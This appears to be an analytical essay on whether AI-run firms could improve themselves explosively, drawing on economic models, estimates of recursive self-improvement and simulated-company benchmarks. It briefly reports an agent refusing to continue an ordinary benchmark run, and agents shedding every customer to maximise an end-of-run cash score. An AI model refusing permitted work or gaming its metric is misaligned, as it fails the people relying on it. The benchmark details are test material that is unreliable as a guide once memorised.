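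The evidence for these shifts is so far anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite research in which junior investment bankers had less contact with senior partners after AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors, much as the model predicts for basic AI.

No firm in the model uses AI for both workers and solvers, because an AI solver would know nothing that an AI worker didn't. A fully automated firm is therefore a single AI agent working alone. If managers exist only to answer questions that workers can't, a company of identical agents doesn't need them. Real agents would still have to divide up the work and the budget, which the model doesn't cover. The model also can't show whether one company would pull ahead of the others, since every firm in it rents the same AI and competition keeps profits at zero.

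### When expertise costs almost nothing

Chatterji and colleagues consider a more extreme world, in which anyone can use AI that surpasses people in most intellectual fields, at almost no cost per use. They do not assess how likely this is, and mostly pose research questions. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, but the company did not support the work.

They begin with a standard equation for a firm's output:

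Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)

K is capital, L is labour and I is intelligence, which appears in both F and A. In F, it is an input the company pays for, like labour or electricity. In A, it raises total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs combined), because better ideas let the company produce more with the same machines and staff. A company-level intelligence explosion would probably depend on this second effect.

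Chatterji and colleagues doubt that a company could easily profit from ideas that cost little to produce. Rivals with the same AI might uncover its trade secrets. A lone founder with many AI employees would run a very different kind of company, but others could build the same workforce at the same low cost. If only a few suppliers controlled the best AI, they could charge enough to take much of their customers' profit margin. A company's own data might still set it apart from its rivals.

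The chapter also suggests treating a firm as a network of production steps. If AI designs a new cake in an hour but the factory needs six months to change its equipment, the company gains little from the faster design. Gains should come more easily near the end of a process, where fewer later steps can cause delays. Rebuilding the whole network around AI could achieve more, but it takes skilled people away from current production. New companies with nothing to rebuild might therefore overtake old ones, unless the old ones have better access to computing power and AI suppliers.

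### Would companies grow or shrink?

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that AGI would allow companies to become enormous. Large producers have an advantage in many industries, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size. Dai attributes much of that cost to people wanting different things. Employees hide information from their bosses, who then spend money checking on them. Dai, like Patel later, expected nearly all of this cost to disappear if the workers were AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted.

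Some mergers that don't make sense today would then become worthwhile. Suppose one mill sells all the flour in a region and one baker sells all the bread. The flour for a loaf costs the mill $2 to produce, nobody buys bread at $10, and every dollar off the price sells another thousand loaves a day. If each maximises its own profit, the mill charges $6 for the flour and the baker charges $8 for the loaf, and together they make $12,000 a day. A merged company would pass the flour on at cost, sell bread for $6 and make $16,000 a day, and shoppers would pay less. Dai concluded that, judged purely on efficiency, copies of one AGI might as well control the entire economy. Some countries might nationalise everything and put one AGI in charge to outcompete other countries.

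In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that his trouble in large companies had been that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Explaining the plan to everyone might take a great deal of work even if they all shared the company's goals. Dai answered that an AGI could run each division almost as a separate company and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitor could become inefficient and the company would have nothing to replace it with. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can coordinate badly.

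Shah and Dai also disagreed about the law, though neither was sure. Shah expected competition authorities to stop such giants, while Dai thought the rules might not cover mergers between monopolies in different industries.

Dai's argument seems strongest on conflicts of interest. It also applies much better to a company made of copies than to Drexler's collection of separate services, which could have conflicting goals. But Dai noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he called this a warning about his own kind of theorising.

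Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic reason for doubting those planners. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, and no single mind has all of it. Prices let people use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers across the world use less without hearing about the mine. Two copies of one AGI can have the same goals while only one of them knows that roadworks have cut off a shop's customers.

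An AGI could pass such news on far more cheaply than a person can. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could weaken Hayek's case by recording local know-how that was once only in people's heads and by letting the centre process much more of it. Decisions would then tend to move to the centre, and firms might grow. Chatterji and colleagues grant that a sufficiently powerful planner could make both markets and firms obsolete, but point out that dividing scarce resources among many agents with different wants is a hard computation even for very advanced AI. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. For example, reports from the shops can't show whether customers would pay for a new kind of bread that nobody has baked yet.

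AI is also making it easier to do without a large company. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, considers AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf, which would cut the costs that Coase thought firms existed to avoid. The paper also warns that agents could swamp sellers with offers, since making one would cost almost nothing, and that sellers could find new ways to obscure their prices.

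*The Headless Firm* suggests that the limit on a company's size may differ by industry, depending on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In medicine, law and software, where knowledge changes quickly, a company has to keep rewriting its internal systems. A large company has more old systems that depend on one another, so its costs rise faster than its size. Any AI tools it builds also fall behind, because the general models improve faster than one firm can adapt them. Such a company may do better to stay small and buy what it needs. Where knowledge changes slowly, this obstacle is much weaker, and a company with good AI managers could keep expanding.

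## How a company could improve itself faster and faster, and what would stop it

AI management might let a company grow very large without making it improve any faster. A company-level intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether anything could improve itself that way and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson led up to the debate in November 2008 by describing an imaginary company.

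### UberTool

Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool presenting its business plan to a venture capitalist. The firm has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main advances to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. UberTool closely resembles what Critch later called a fully general tech company. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but they usually run out quickly, and at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

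Hanson thinks the nearest thing to a real UberTool was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. A good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use tools. Engelbart's inventions don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

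Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but he blamed a weak feedback loop. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the hard part of writing is thinking of something good to say. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work now done elsewhere.

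This answers part of Hanson's case. Many copies of a capable AI could plausibly produce thousands of small insights about how to build a tool. They would have more trouble replacing users, because a firm that keeps its tools to itself never learns what a million outside users would have done with them. Yudkowsky also conceded that a firm can't improve the chips and electricity it buys. The more of its supply chain a firm brings in-house, the more its improvements help it make further improvements, so a company trying to become an UberTool has a reason to make its own chips and generate its own power.

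A commenter on *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later LessWrong guide to these posts, raised a more ordinary problem with UberTool's plan, which is that it invests far too much in productivity while the firm is still small. A small firm has to divide its profits between growth and productivity. Working out a better process costs the same whatever the firm's size, but a large firm can use the result in more places. If a $1 million project saves each shop in a bakery chain $10,000 a year, it pays for itself in ten years with ten shops and in one year with a hundred. The commenter thought an AI might be an exception, because it could also grow quickly and because a business without people would work so unusually that many easy improvements would remain to be made.

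### When each doubling comes sooner

Economists have an equation for whether gains like UberTool's build up or die away. Let A be the company's capability, such as the amount of useful work its AI can do on a given set of computers, and let R be its research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress gets with more research. At λ = 0.7, doubling the research effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. At β = 1, a company that has doubled its capability improves at half its former rate unless it does more research.

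While people do the research, R can rise only as fast as the company hires and, on Penrose's account, absorbs them. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of computers, R rises in step with A, because better software gets more research out of the same machines. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

and growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, two companies that differ only in β have very different futures:

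| | λ = 0.7, β = 1 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 3.4 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 52 years | 26 days |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 30 years | 5.8 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take ten years. The first company is still slowing down, even though it has automated all its research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

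### Where the formula breaks

The second company's doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

12 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months

Taken literally, the formula gives the company infinite capability in less than eight years. The company would have about 35 seconds to design, train, test and install a new system for the hundredth doubling, so the formula must stop applying well before then.

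In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out what it would take for capability to become infinite in a finite time. Ord treats improvement as a series of separate rounds and calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. Capability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a similar result from a different model, in which any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time.

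The process is still fast without the infinity. If each round doubles the second company's capability and no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that minimum after about seven years. From then on, the company's capability grows at a steady 4,096-fold a year.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would be steady while people do the research, then speed up as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be steady again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as capability neared a ceiling. The ceiling might come from the physics of chips or a lack of training data on some subjects. It might also come much earlier, from flaws in the AI that started the process.

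The length of the development cycle also limits how much a company can speed up its improvement by spending more. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures how much further improvement each gain produces, after allowing for research getting harder. If that number is 1.5 and a new system takes six months to develop, the extra gains can grow by at most half every six months, whatever the company spends on research. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or get more improvement from each gain.

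### Estimates from AI research

The available estimates of λ and β come from research on software and AI. They are only a rough guide to whole companies, which also have to improve their factories, sales and purchasing.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio of λ to β in three areas of AI research. Under full automation, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1.

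On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That speed depends heavily on λ. The accelerating company in the table has the same ratio, 1.4, but both its exponents are half as large. It would need about 31 months for the same tenfold speed-up if its first doubling took 4.5 months. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. The models that Ord and others use rule out a λ above 1. I would therefore rely more on the ratio than on the 17 months.

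The ratio could also be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly while the software improved, so some of the progress credited to ideas may have come from hardware, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make it too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who wrote published papers, a crude measure that could make the ratio too high or too low.

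Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the world, as they could if only the total amount of research effort mattered. The paper therefore replaces the single number for capability with two measures, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each computer. Doing more kinds of task spreads the same computers more thinly, while AI that only gets more efficient eventually has to wait for people to finish the tasks it can't do. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the return to research exceeds 1 on both measures.

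Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. How fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether that happens, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency improvement accelerate, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

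Cunningham and colleagues looked at the feedback loop as it stood in 2026, when people still did much of the research. They used an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI, on which two successive Claude models differed by one point. They calculated that each extra point would have to make research 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, based on engineers at Anthropic who said AI had made them four times as productive. They thought the engineers were probably overestimating, but also that the gain per point was rising. This result doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, whose 17 months begin only once AI does all the research.

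Together, these estimates suggest that an explosion in AI software is about as likely as not once the research is automated, though they are very uncertain. They are less informative about the rest of a company. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may first speed up on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making an algorithm run faster, while AI's broader abilities improve at an ordinary pace. A company's research department could then improve explosively while its sales department hardly changes.

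### Profits, prices and rivals

So far we have assumed that the number of computers is fixed. A company can use its profits to buy more, and Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already happening in AI firms, where better models bring in revenue that pays for the chips and data to build even better ones.

Reinvestment can keep a company's growth from slowing. Suppose the research effort of the company with λ = 0.7 and β = 1 depends on both the quality of its AI and the number of its computers. If each doubling of capability also pays for 35% more computers, the company grows at a steady rate. If it pays for more, growth accelerates.

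Whether the company can afford enough computing for its growth to speed up depends on its prices. Suppose that doubling its capability doubles what it can produce, and that it always spends the same share of its revenue on renting computers. To sell twice as much, it will probably have to charge less. If it cuts its price by 29%, revenue rises by 42%, which is enough for growth to speed up. If it has to cut its price by 37%, revenue rises by only 26%, and growth slows down. Growth speeds up only if the price cut is smaller than about a third.

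A company that has flooded its own market therefore has a good reason to enter another one, where its first sales won't lower the price of everything it already sells. This links the feedback loop to Critch's definition, because a company that can move into almost any industry has many more places to earn the money that funds the loop.

Much of the benefit never comes back to the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which people value chatbots at much more than the firms earn from them. AI developers also fund much of their spending from outside investment, so the loop depends partly on investors' expectations. It can speed up before the profits arrive and stop abruptly if investors lose confidence.

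Some of the benefit goes to rivals. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge leaks from the firm that produced it to other firms, and Burtsev shows that spillovers can make a whole industry accelerate when no single firm in it could. Imagine two firms, where every 1% gain at one leads to a further 0.7% at the same firm and 0.4% at the other, after allowing for harder research. If the first firm makes a 1% gain on its own, the next rounds go like this:

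| Round | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.70% | 0.40% | 1.10% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 0.56% | 1.21% | 0.09% |

With the second firm, the total grows every round, whereas without it the gains would shrink to 0.7% and then 0.49%. But the difference between the two firms almost disappears, so growth would be explosive without either firm pulling far ahead. Anyone arguing that one company will outgrow the rest has to show both that the gains build up and that the company can keep most of them.

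Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best firm in an industry leads the others. The gap tends to be small when information leaks, when firms share standards or buy from one another, and when governments enforce competition law. It widens when past success provides the resources for more, or when a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how quickly a firm's output feeds into its next round of work. In his view, a fast loop makes even a short head start dangerous. If a company's AI researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people, a 50-minute lead gives them about a year's extra work.

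If a company sells its best AI to everyone, its rivals get the same help. Using the AI only in-house helps the company keep its gains, but means giving up revenue and the small insights that users provide. The better choice depends on how quickly rivals could copy the AI anyway.

### Steps that stay slow

Even a company with plenty of money and no leaks has work that AI can't hurry. Suppose a bakery chain takes 100 days to decide on a new loaf. It spends 90 of them on research, recipes, costings and meetings, and the last ten on a trial in a few shops. AI makes the first 90 days of work 20 times faster, so they take 4.5 days, and the trial still takes ten. The whole cycle falls to 14.5 days:

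1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20) ≈ 6.9

Making 90% of the work 20 times faster makes the whole cycle only about seven times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI then makes the same work another 20 times faster, the cycle still takes 10.2 days, and speeding up that work further can never make the cycle more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. The trial now takes up nearly all the time, and AI planning doesn't shorten it because customers still eat bread at the same speed.

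AI developers have slow steps too. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. A developer can avoid some of these delays by improving a model it has already trained or finding a method that needs less training. Similarly, the bakery chain could skip the trial for a loaf that closely resembles an old one. But removing one delay still leaves the company with the next longest one.

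Growth keeps speeding up only if the company continues to shrink the slow part of its work. For example, if AI cut the trial to one day, the 14.5-day cycle would fall to 5.5 days. If the company can't continue shrinking the slow part, it gets what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress is fast for a while and then slows to the pace of whatever AI hasn't improved. A growth spurt can still make a company very rich, and until it ends, it looks much like the start of an explosion.

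### Signs of a tech company singularity

Outsiders can't observe λ or β inside a company. They can look for four signs, though each of them also has more ordinary causes.

| Sign | What to look for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that rises with reinvestment | Each round of reinvested profit adds a larger percentage to output than the last | A one-off gain from new software, or a rush of outside investment |
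| Leadership in unrelated industries within a year | The company overtakes the leaders in, say, shipping and medicine with businesses it built itself | Buying the leading firms |
| Rivals that cannot catch up | The lead keeps growing although rivals spend as much and can study the products | Patents, exclusive contracts, or customers who can't easily switch |
| A rising share of world output | The value the company adds, minus what it buys from suppliers, grows faster than the world economy for years | Mergers, or a temporary shortage that raises its prices |

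Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because a large budget can produce fast progress without one, and a real loop may start too slowly for anyone to notice. A rising growth rate also doesn't mean that growth will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which is faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

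Telling acceleration from luck can also take a long time. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a rising rate from a steady one. For the accelerating company in the earlier example, with improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 45. The company would need roughly four and a half years to make that many, and by then it would be improving more than twice as fast as at the start. This assumes the observer sees every improvement when it happens and knows the starting rate. People outside the company would see only the products it released, so they would probably need longer.

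The gap between rivals may be more revealing, if people measure it in capability as well as time. If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one year behind, the leader is twice as capable as the rival at the end of the first year. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable after seven years. If β is 0.5 instead, the leader is 4.8 times as capable after five years and 76 times as capable after seven. A steady lead of about a year could therefore mean either that the rival is catching up in capability or that it has almost no chance of doing so.

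Leadership in unrelated industries is the sign closest to Critch's definition, but a capable company might hold back from entering them, or sell AI to the existing leaders instead. Its share of world output would then reflect capability that its list of industries doesn't, but only late in its growth. A company that produces a thousandth of the world's output has to double its output relative to everyone else's ten times before it produces half, and after seven doublings its share is still only about 11%.

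## Tests in simulated companies

When a real company grows quickly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is good management, luck or generous investors. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by simulating a company, putting an AI agent in charge and running the same period several times. These tests mainly provide evidence about whether AI can perform the functions of management.

In June 2026, researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench, one of the most detailed of these tests. An agent spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription and starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end, and a run stops early if the balance drops below zero.

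### How NovaMind makes and loses money

According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent has 34 tools and a company database with 19 tables, and it writes its own programs to combine them. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development, rents computing capacity, pays for customer support and negotiates with large customers. It can also read and post on a simulated social network.

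Subscribers pay every 30 days. The agent can earn a little more by showing advertisements inside the product, but customers then like it less. Spending starts immediately, but the customers it brings in may not pay for weeks. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 in the first 30 days before the spending began to pay off.

NovaMind's potential customers belong to 26 groups. The agent can't see how much they would pay or how good they expect the product to be, and it has to buy market research to find some of the groups at all. When a subscription comes up for renewal, an ordinary customer considers every plan within their budget and picks the one with the largest surplus:

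surplus = quality the customer perceives − quality the customer expects at that price

A customer cancels if every plan has a negative surplus. Suppose someone paying $25 a month expects a quality of 60 at that price, and the product scores 64. If a rival's launch raises the expectation to 66 and no other plan suits them, they cancel at the next renewal, even though NovaMind has changed nothing.

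Rivals in the simulation can match between a fifth and a half of NovaMind's general improvements at a time, which is a simple form of spillover. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy, but they have diminishing returns because quality rises with the logarithm of spending. Doubling daily spending on one group from $6,000 to $12,000 produces only about 55% more improvement. A simulated business cycle also changes demand, and the agent sees the economic figures only after a delay.

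### What the agents did with it

The Princeton team ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
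| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |

Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, and an owner with only one company might prefer a more consistent manager, even if its best result was lower. But the three models that never went bankrupt all lost more than 60% of their starting cash, so caution alone didn't work either.

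These revised results differ greatly from those that news outlets reported in June. The Decoder reported scores of $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. It also noted that one of Fable 5's runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some requests in the other two. A fixed program used for comparison scored $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the parts of the simulator it relies on did not change. But the agents' scores fell so far that the exact amounts deserve little weight.

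Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans until the last weeks and spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51% on such improvements, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, spent 11%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also better than the weakest models at finding the advertising channel that worked for each group and at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. Both wrote programs to estimate which customers would cancel, and their notes contained more if-then plans.

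When in trouble, Claude Opus 4.7 spent less and waited. This kept it in business for all 500 days in two runs, but it never found enough paying customers.

Some of the winning strategies would worry a real owner because they leave a company that a buyer would pay very little for. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had let them all go by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Only cash counts at the end, so an agent loses nothing by winding the business down once new customers cost more than they will pay in the remaining days.

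The software around a model also affects its results. When the team ran Claude Fable 5 inside Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, two products made for programmers, both models acted less often and earned less. The team suspects that instructions written for software development caused this. The scores therefore measure a model together with its tools and memory, and a better set-up might raise the same model's score.

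### Why a fixed program did better

A rule-based baseline, a program used for comparison that contains no language model, scored $15.76 million, more than any agent in the revised results. It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and targets one customer group throughout. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Once a week, it adjusts its computing capacity to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all optional spending. It does no market research and never negotiates.

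The comparison favors the program. The program looks up the best advertising channel for its customer group in the simulator's own table, whereas the agents have to work this out from sales records. The team also tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed as the agents and reported the best one. Each agent had three attempts and began each without knowing the results of the others. Much of the program's success therefore comes from what its designers knew about NovaMind's market.

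Another advantage is that it doesn't react to chance. Suppose a baker's customers want an average of 100 loaves a day, with random ups and downs. If the baker always makes 100, the error each day is the size of that day's random variation. Making the number customers wanted the day before typically increases the error by 41%, because it then includes both days' variation. An agent that rethinks its prices after every bad week can make the same mistake, especially because CEO-Bench clears the agent's record of past actions each week and leaves it only its own notes.

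But steadiness helps only if the plan is good. Opus 4.7 was steady too, but it kept saving money, while the program kept investing as long as it could afford to. If demand for bread grows every month, the baker who always makes 100 loaves soon does worse than the one who makes as many as customers ordered the day before.

The program also didn't run NovaMind especially well. The Princeton team estimated that an excellent manager could finish with about $2.2 billion, roughly 140 times as much. That estimate is very loose. The team assumed a company that wins and keeps every customer group at the highest price the group would pay, then cut the result by about half to allow for problems. They didn't check whether a company with $1 million could pay for such growth in time. Even so, a manager who understood more than one group of customers could probably have made much more money.

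### Raising money before it runs out

Agents did even worse at staying solvent when Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put 11 models in charge of a simulated lender's finances. The company begins with $15 million and 5,000 borrowers, and the agent has to keep it going for 132 months. This test, EnterpriseArena, gives a company that survives a score of

5 × revenue in the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

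so, unlike in CEO-Bench, an agent gains nothing by running the business down at the end.

Each month, the agent can close the books, ask for outside money or do nothing. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts, but then it can't ask for money that month. A request for money may fail, and a successful one brings in only 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later, so the agent usually has to ask before it needs the money. Loans are easier to get than money from new shareholders, but the company has to pay interest on them.

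Only 16% of the runs lasted all 132 months. Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months and never survived. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights made many forecasts but never closed the books, and it survived one run in five. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights built up cash while the economy was good and survived four runs in five.

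Han and colleagues also had two experienced finance professionals play the game. Both survived, and their scores averaged $152.2 million, compared with $78.8 million for the small Qwen model. They closed the books in 94% of months. They rarely asked for money, but three-quarters of their requests succeeded, compared with a quarter of the model's.

Two people are a small sample, and they may have already known the simulator. The two experts who checked it for realism also had 8 and 14 years of experience, so they were quite possibly the same people. The gap is still large, and the agents' mistakes were often simple. A program that closed the books on schedule and reminded GPT-5.4 to check its cash might have prevented some of them, although Han and colleagues didn't test this.

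### Four advisers who disagree

Managers also have to decide whose advice to trust. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 13 situations where a chief executive must move money between parts of a company. Its test shares the name CEO-Bench with another test. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing each give advice based on information the others don't have. A fixed set of rules then scores the plan on how well the model weighed the advice, how boldly it acted, and whether the plan fits earlier decisions and stays within the company's limits.

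The models scored between 64 and 74 out of 100 overall. They rarely broke a hard limit and most often failed by moving too little money, in 21 of the 65 plans. In one case, a company with about eight months of cash has a promising division whose market is growing fast. The head of marketing wants to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources there, and the head of finance warns that lenders may object. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% and scored 54.

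In another case, the market for a division the company had been building up suddenly shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the resources and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88. Claude 3.5 Haiku was too bold in the first case and too timid in this one, so a taste for risk alone doesn't explain its mistakes.

These scores measure how closely a plan matches what the designers consider sensible, and a real chief executive who disagreed with the designers might be right. The test doesn't simulate whether the company then grows or fails. Each model had one try per situation, and all five were small or fairly old by 2026, so the test is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how good the best ones are.

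Dai and colleagues say the caution they found fits an observation by Timo Stoeber and colleagues (2026) that language models tend towards conformity in strategy. Ryan Allen and Rory McDonald (2026) tested AI in strategy simulations. Dai and colleagues summarize the two studies as finding that leading models could write coherent strategies but had trouble adapting, responding to competitors and setting a company apart from its rivals. The last weakness matters for the claim that automated firms do better than others, because if similar models give every company similar advice, each may be run competently without gaining an edge.

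### Shops, suppliers and fraud

Other simulations focus on the day-to-day running of a business. In Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, an agent runs an AI start-up for a year with $200,000. It must choose jobs, assign employees to them and try to spot dishonest clients. According to the documentation, the company must also build a reputation in four fields. The simulation is deterministic, so the same decisions under the same settings always produce the same result.

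*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers more of a merchant's work. It gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run up to four online shops for a year, using data on 6,886 products from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. Agents have to find goods, bargain with suppliers, set prices, ship orders and handle returns. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are frauds.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with an average of ¥1,431,425 over five runs. Claude Fable 5 came second with about ¥805,000, but it made more profit per action because it used its tools 1,469 times in a year, compared with 3,668 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

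GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. More than 18% of its spending on stock went to dishonest suppliers, compared with 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7, which finished with only ¥259,000. Fraud costs little in this simulation because dishonest suppliers deliver most of the goods or overcharge by amounts an honest supplier might also ask. A real shop that kept selling faulty goods might face lawsuits or lose its place on the marketplace, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol's approach much less attractive.

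Payment delays caused worse problems than fraud. Customers' payments spend nine days in escrow, and the agent then has to withdraw them. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs ended in bankruptcy on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Its average across all five runs was still ¥702,000, which obscures the risk of bankruptcy. If the two bankrupt runs ended close to zero, the other three must have averaged nearly ¥1.2 million.

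The finding most relevant to the idea of a company that keeps improving itself is that the agents learned little during the year. When they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models did no better than if the prices they had already negotiated were put in random order, and most did clearly worse. For 17 models, the share of deals made with fraudulent suppliers rose over the year. Agents often returned to the same ones, partly because no message identified which supplier had sent a faulty batch.

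Fan and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The simulation deletes old parts of the conversation when it gets too long, which can remove the record of a good price. Agents can keep up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of their actions involved these notes. The model that learned best was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by Alibaba, where most of the paper's authors work, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test, which is possible because the code is public. The problem is a fairly small obstacle to automated management if better note-keeping solves it, but a more serious one if agents write down the right lessons and still don't act on them.

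### A vending machine and a rising score

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a smaller business over a similar period. An agent starts with $500 and has a year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco, which costs it $2 a day. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email and restocks the machine. After running real vending machines, Andon Labs added suppliers who cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

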